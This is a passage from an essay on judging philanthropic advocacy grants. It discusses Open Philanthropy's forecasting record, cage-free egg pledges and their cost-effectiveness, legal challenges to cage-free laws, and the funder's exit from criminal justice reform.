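Open Philanthropy's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50 per cent. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecaster scores 0. Prieto explains that staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

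Even this modest record may overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because they usually scored their own forecasts, and about 490 overdue forecasts had no score. Many of the forecasts were about a group's activities, such as hiring staff, or about whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, so a funder could predict all of these correctly and still know little about whether its grants did any good.

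GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews 198 forecasts and reports similar results. Likely events happened slightly less often than staff expected, and unlikely ones slightly more often. GiveWell also found that it and the groups it funds were often too optimistic about how long things would take. Setting a date to review a grant is useful only if somebody has paid for data that will arrive by then. In January 2022, for example, GiveWell gave a 60 per cent chance that by April 2023 it would rate its chlorine dispenser grant at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash. In April 2023, staff didn't have enough new data to update the rating. The survey that found far fewer users than expected came more than two years later.

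### The cage-free egg campaigns

Open Philanthropy began funding farm animal welfare in 2016, when the largest groups in the field had budgets of a few million dollars a year and most tried to persuade people to change their diets. It paid groups such as The Humane League and Mercy for Animals to press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Battery cages give each hen less floor space than a sheet of paper. Campaigners negotiated with executives and organised petitions and protests.

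Companies gave in quickly. *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?* (Bollard 2019) reports that over 300 American companies made cage-free pledges between 2015 and 2017, mostly with a deadline of 2025. Their eggs came from more than 240 million hens, and fewer than 50 full-time advocates had won the pledges. Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, was already worried that companies wouldn't keep their word. Marriott and Burger King had postponed earlier pledges, and Disney and Hilton had only partly kept theirs.

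That summer Saulius Šimčikas estimated what the campaigns had achieved, in Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*. The basic calculation was:

chicken-years per dollar = chickens affected × share of pledges kept × years of impact ÷ cost

Šimčikas counted the pledges that all charities won between 2005 and 2018 for both hens and broilers (chickens raised for meat). He subtracted hens that would have gone cage-free anyway, which left 240 to 390 million. He expected companies to keep their cage-free pledges for 48 to 84 per cent of the hens covered, and the change to last 4 to 36 years. The result was 9 to 120 chicken-years per dollar. These ranges were his own judgement, and he considered how long the change would last one of the main sources of uncertainty.

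The estimate left out the future cost of making companies keep their pledges. Šimčikas therefore had to assume that campaigners would spend little on enforcement, which he thought unlikely. This makes the figure a poor guide for a funder, because someone has to pay for enforcement or accept that companies will break more pledges.

### After the deadlines

*Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reviewed progress on cage-free pledges seven months before most of their deadlines. By then, 45 per cent of American hens, 62 per cent of European hens and 82 per cent of British hens were cage-free. Across the three markets, 150 million fewer hens were in cages than a decade earlier. McDonald's, Starbucks, Amazon and Costco had kept their pledges. Walmart, Kroger and Target had backed away from theirs, and Albertsons and Marriott had quietly removed the promise to reach 100 per cent.

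The companies blamed weak demand, high prices and bird flu. Bollard and Buckland reply that cage-free eggs cost producers only 19 cents more per dozen than caged eggs. Target sold its cheapest cage-free dozen for $4.69 in Chicago, $1.70 more than caged eggs, but for $2.99 in Michigan, where the law bans caged eggs. These prices are good evidence that much of the price difference was the retailer's choice, though they come from a few shops on one date.

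The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) finds that most manufacturers kept their promises, including Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey's. The group's *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?* (2026) adds that some others had removed their policies or stopped reporting. Foodservice companies, which run canteens and catering, were sharply divided, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026).

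The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) lists three reports for the year, on manufacturers, foodservice and restaurants. None covers supermarkets, although in 2019 Bollard cited a government estimate that retailers accounted for 81 per cent of the eggs under pledge. Even if most manufacturers kept their promises, most of the promised eggs could therefore still come from cages.

Campaigners and funders also use several measures of success that are easy to confuse:

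| Measure | Result | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges due by 2024 that companies have kept | 92% | Leaves out the 2025 deadlines and counts a small hotel the same as a supermarket chain |
| Companies with pledges that had kept them by June 2025 | Over 1,400 of 2,700 | Includes pledges that weren't yet due |
| American hens outside cages in May 2026 | 48% | Includes hens that state laws got out of cages |

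The 92 per cent figure comes from Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. The share of hens is more useful because it measures what happened on farms. Šimčikas calculated that 62 to 80 per cent of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2026 for companies to keep every pledge. Estimates of the starting share, around 2015, range from about 6 to 13 per cent. On any of these numbers, the country got between half and three-quarters of the way from the starting share to the required one, which is consistent with the 33 to 85 per cent follow-through that Šimčikas predicted for the United States. Egg producers forecast the outcome even more accurately. In a survey that Šimčikas cited, they predicted on average that 43 per cent of eggs would be cage-free in 2025.

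### What the campaigns cost and caused

*It Only Takes 50 Cents* (Mills and Sweeney, 2025) gives The Humane League's own estimate for 2015 to 2024, which is about two hens per dollar spent on winning and enforcing pledges. Mills and Sweeney multiply the hens each pledge covers by the share of the pledge that the company has fulfilled, then halve the total because other groups and new laws deserve some of the credit.

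This figure can't be compared directly with 9 to 120 because the units are different. The Humane League counts each hen's place in a company's supply once, however many years it stays cage-free. If the change lasts for Šimčikas's range of 4 to 36 years, two hens equal 8 to 72 hen-years. The estimates therefore roughly agree, although one covers a single charity's work on hens and the other covers the whole movement's work on hens and broilers.

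The newer estimate improves on the older one by including enforcement and using actual progress. It also assumes that companies that don't report have made no progress, which lowers the result. But the charity is evaluating itself, and it hasn't published the underlying data because it thinks readers would misinterpret them. The 50 per cent share of the credit is also a judgement. If the charity deserved a quarter, a dollar would have spared one hen.

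The average may also overstate what the next dollar will achieve. Mills and Sweeney expect the remaining companies to take more time and money. Enforcement can work. Bollard reports that The Humane League campaigned against Marriott and Hilton after they missed deadlines, and won broader pledges with tighter timetables. But it had to campaign twice against the same companies, so a funder that budgets only for winning pledges will underestimate the cost.

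Nobody knows how many hens would have left cages without the campaigns. The Humane League believes almost none would. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that companies may have made pledges for other reasons, such as new laws. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones. In the United States, campaigners helped to pass many of the state laws, so a funder who supports both corporate and legislative campaigns may not need to separate their effects, but a funder choosing between them does need to.

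Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* concludes that cage-free systems are better because hens can walk, spread their wings and lay in nests. But hens may suffer more injuries in these systems, and death rates tend to be higher until farmers learn to run them. PETA's *Bit of a Shocker* (2026) argues that cage-free systems do surprisingly little for hens and can sometimes cause more suffering. PETA opposes eating eggs at all, so it has a reason to stress the faults of any egg farm, while the groups that won cage-free pledges have a reason to play them down. The evidence on death rates makes PETA's position less convincing where farmers are experienced, but it is also a reason not to count every cage-free hen as having a good life.

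Even with these deductions, the campaigns seem to have been worth funding. They were cheap, and the number of caged hens fell by far more than one would expect from leaflets about diet. If three-quarters of the progress would have happened anyway, advocacy would still account for about 37 million fewer hens in cages.

### Attempts to undo cage-free laws

Opponents have tried to reverse the laws as well as the pledges. In 2025 Nevada's governor delayed a ban on caged eggs by 120 days, and Arizona's governor delayed one by seven years. *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule* (Fischer, 2026) reports that a judge then threw out the Arizona rule. The state's agriculture department had made the rule, and the judge rejected its claim to broad authority over such matters.

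The federal government has sued California and Michigan, arguing that a 1970 law on inspecting egg products overrides state cage-free laws (Sullivan, *The Federal Government vs. Prop 12*, 2026). A judge dismissed the Michigan case in October (CBS News, *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production*, 2026). California voters approved Proposition 12 with over 60 per cent support, and by August it had survived attacks from Congress, the administration and the pork industry (Millstein, *Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives*, 2026).

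The Humane League points out that no state has ever repealed a cage-free law. That is encouraging, but hens in Arizona still lost their protection through a delay and a court ruling. Investment in cage-free farming may protect hens better than the law does. A farmer who has paid for cage-free barns has less reason to go back, even if the law changes. Bollard and Buckland also write that almost all the equipment makers they asked at a trade fair had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe.

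A later government can undo part of a policy victory, as happened with American climate policy. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy for a decade or more. In 2025 a new Congress ended the tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, and President Trump again ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon capture mostly survived. The Clean Air Task Force, a favourite of effective altruists, had long promoted those technologies, which had supporters in both parties. But it had also campaigned against methane leaks, and Congress postponed a charge on them until 2034. An evaluator who counted ten years of benefits in 2022 would now have to reduce that estimate by different amounts for different parts of the law.

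The helmet donor's estimate assumes that the law stays in force for the full five years. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance at the end of each year that a new government repeals it. The expected duration is then:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 4.1 years

The first estimate falls from 500 deaths prevented to about 410, and shrinkage reduces that to about 195, just below the 200 for nets. The campaign's estimate is lower than the one for nets if the annual risk of repeal is above about 8 per cent, so the donor should find out which parties support the law and whether the next government could cancel it without a vote.

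### Housing and pandemic preparedness

Open Philanthropy was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for rules that allow more homes. Earlier reforms had repeatedly failed because homeowners organised against them, and many progressives feared that new building would drive out poorer residents. The first activists were more credible and influential than expected, so Open Philanthropy increased its support. The movement has since helped win California's SB 79, which allows taller buildings near public transport, and New York's "City of Yes", the city's largest zoning reform in 60 years.

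Staged grants are meant to let funders increase support in response to early progress. But this account comes from the funder, and rising rents might have produced some reform anyway. The laws are also recent, and they only permit homes, which developers still have to build before rents can fall.

The same funder's advocacy for pandemic preparedness went worse. After COVID-19, it supported groups that wanted the American government to spend more on preventing the next pandemic. The effort had early momentum, but Congress never authorised most of the proposed funding. The grants may still have been a good decision, because even a small chance of securing billions of dollars could justify spending a few million.

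A single result is weak evidence of whether a campaign works. On the corrected estimate, the helmet campaign raises the chance of a law from 30 to 39 per cent. Suppose the donor thinks it equally likely that the campaign has this effect or none. The probability that it works then falls only from 50 to 47 per cent if the law fails, and rises only to 57 per cent if the law passes. A researcher would need results from more than 100 such campaigns to tell the two possibilities apart with any confidence.

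A funder could abuse this argument by saying after any failure that the campaign was always a long shot. Written forecasts make this harder. Suppose a funder gives each of 30 unrelated campaigns a 10 per cent chance of success. If those forecasts are right, the chance that all 30 fail is only about 4 per cent, so a funder whose campaigns all failed should conclude that its forecasts were too high.

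### Leaving criminal justice reform

The United States imprisons a much larger share of its people than most countries. Open Philanthropy funded efforts to safely reduce the number of prisoners, and in 2015 hired Chloe Cockburn to lead the work. It described its decision to enter the field as largely a bet on her. As a rough test, it valued a year of prison avoided at $50,000 and required each dollar to do 100 dollars' worth of good, so it would pay up to $500 for each year avoided.

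In 2019 Open Philanthropy raised its bar to about 1,000x. Cockburn said in a 2020 interview that her programme's estimate was about 250x, although she thought the true value was closer to 1,000x. Open Philanthropy left the field in 2021 and turned the programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million to spend over three and a half years. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* reports that Open Philanthropy had made more than $130 million in grants by then, and says it left because GiveWell's charities could use large sums more cost-effectively.

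In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere (2022) argues that Open Philanthropy should have left the field sooner. He puts its total spending at nearly $200 million, about half of it after the 2019 reassessment. He also estimates the cost of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health. His model assumes that spending $2 billion to $20 billion would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of cutting the prison population by 25 to 75 per cent.

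Sempere first reported an average cost of $76,000 per QALY. Commenters pointed out that he should have divided the cost by the average number of QALYs gained, rather than averaging the cost per QALY. Suppose a $1 million grant is equally likely to gain 100 QALYs or one. The cost is either $10,000 or $1 million per QALY, and the average of those is $505,000. But the grant gains 50.5 QALYs on average, so it costs about $20,000 per QALY. With the same correction, Sempere's figure fell to about $8,200. He estimated $245 per QALY for bed nets and $690 for GiveDirectly's cash payments.

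Sweeping reform still looks more than 30 times as expensive as nets. The correction matters more for the best individual projects. Sempere estimated that closing Rikers Island, a New York jail, would cost about $840 per QALY, close to the figure for cash. The model also leaves out crimes that released prisoners might commit and government savings on prisons, so its exact results deserve little trust. The funder's own estimates, which also favoured GiveWell's charities, are a stronger reason for leaving.

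Sempere suggests several reasons for the delay, including inertia and the awkwardness of ending a bet on a particular person. He also noticed a burst of large grants soon after the 2019 reassessment. Staff replied that these were multi-year grants, which the public database records in full in the year of approval. They added that the programme's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, and that they had left the field slowly so that groups in other fields would trust the funder enough to hire people and start large projects.

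The reply explains the burst, but it also confirms that the budget didn't fall for two years after the funder had found better uses for the money. A gradual exit has value because charities suffer when a large funder withdraws suddenly, but Sempere doubts that Open Philanthropy would have agreed at the start to spend $100 million on leaving. The funder could have avoided much of the dispute by deciding at the start how long it would stay and how much it would pay to wind down. When it later entered other fields, such as air quality in South Asia, it announced that it expected to stay at least five years.

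Sempere also criticises the forecasts because staff mostly made predictions about individual grants, when more money depended on whether to fund the field at all. He proposes paying outsiders to find faults in a programme, or letting them bet on whether the funder will come to regret it. Outsiders would have less reason to protect the programme, but they would also know less about it.

### Signs that a grant is in trouble

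Goals that change after the results come in are an early warning sign. Kroger promised to stop selling caged eggs, then said progress was slow because its customers bought so few cage-free eggs. Funders can also shift their goals. When Open Philanthropy left criminal justice, it praised the team for influencing the field's priorities, attracting other donors and contributing to "notable wins". It didn't estimate how many years of prison its grants had avoided, though it had used that measure to choose them. The achievements may be real, but almost any large programme can claim to have influenced its field.

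Another warning sign is a report that treats outputs, such as pledges, as outcomes. Coefficient Giving now says that cage-free pledges have improved the lives of more than 250 million birds a year. Its staff had counted 150 million fewer caged hens in America and Europe. The difference may come from other countries, but the larger number may also include hens that companies have only promised to help. The helmet donor would make the equivalent mistake by counting 2,500 deaths as prevented when the law passed, before anyone had checked what riders were wearing.

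Of the bad reasons for continuing, past spending is the hardest to recognise because it can look like a good one. Suppose the helmet donor has spent $500,000 and the campaign needs another $500,000 to reach a vote. Nets would prevent 100 deaths for that money, and finishing the campaign would prevent 450 if the law is winnable. The donor should finish if the chance that the law is winnable is above 22 per cent. This is half the 44 per cent needed at the start, because only half the cost remains. But if the campaign has collapsed and the organisers need a new $1 million to begin again, the chance must be above 44 per cent, however much the donor has already spent.

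Outsiders have trouble spotting these problems because funders choose which grants to discuss. Coefficient Giving's page about risky grants describes protein research, housing and cage-free eggs at length as successes. It admits to failures more briefly, including the pandemic work, and doesn't mention criminal justice reform. Readers can't work out from the page how often its risky grants succeed. The helmet donor could publish the forecasts and stopping rules before the campaign starts, so that other funders hear about the campaign even if the bill fails.
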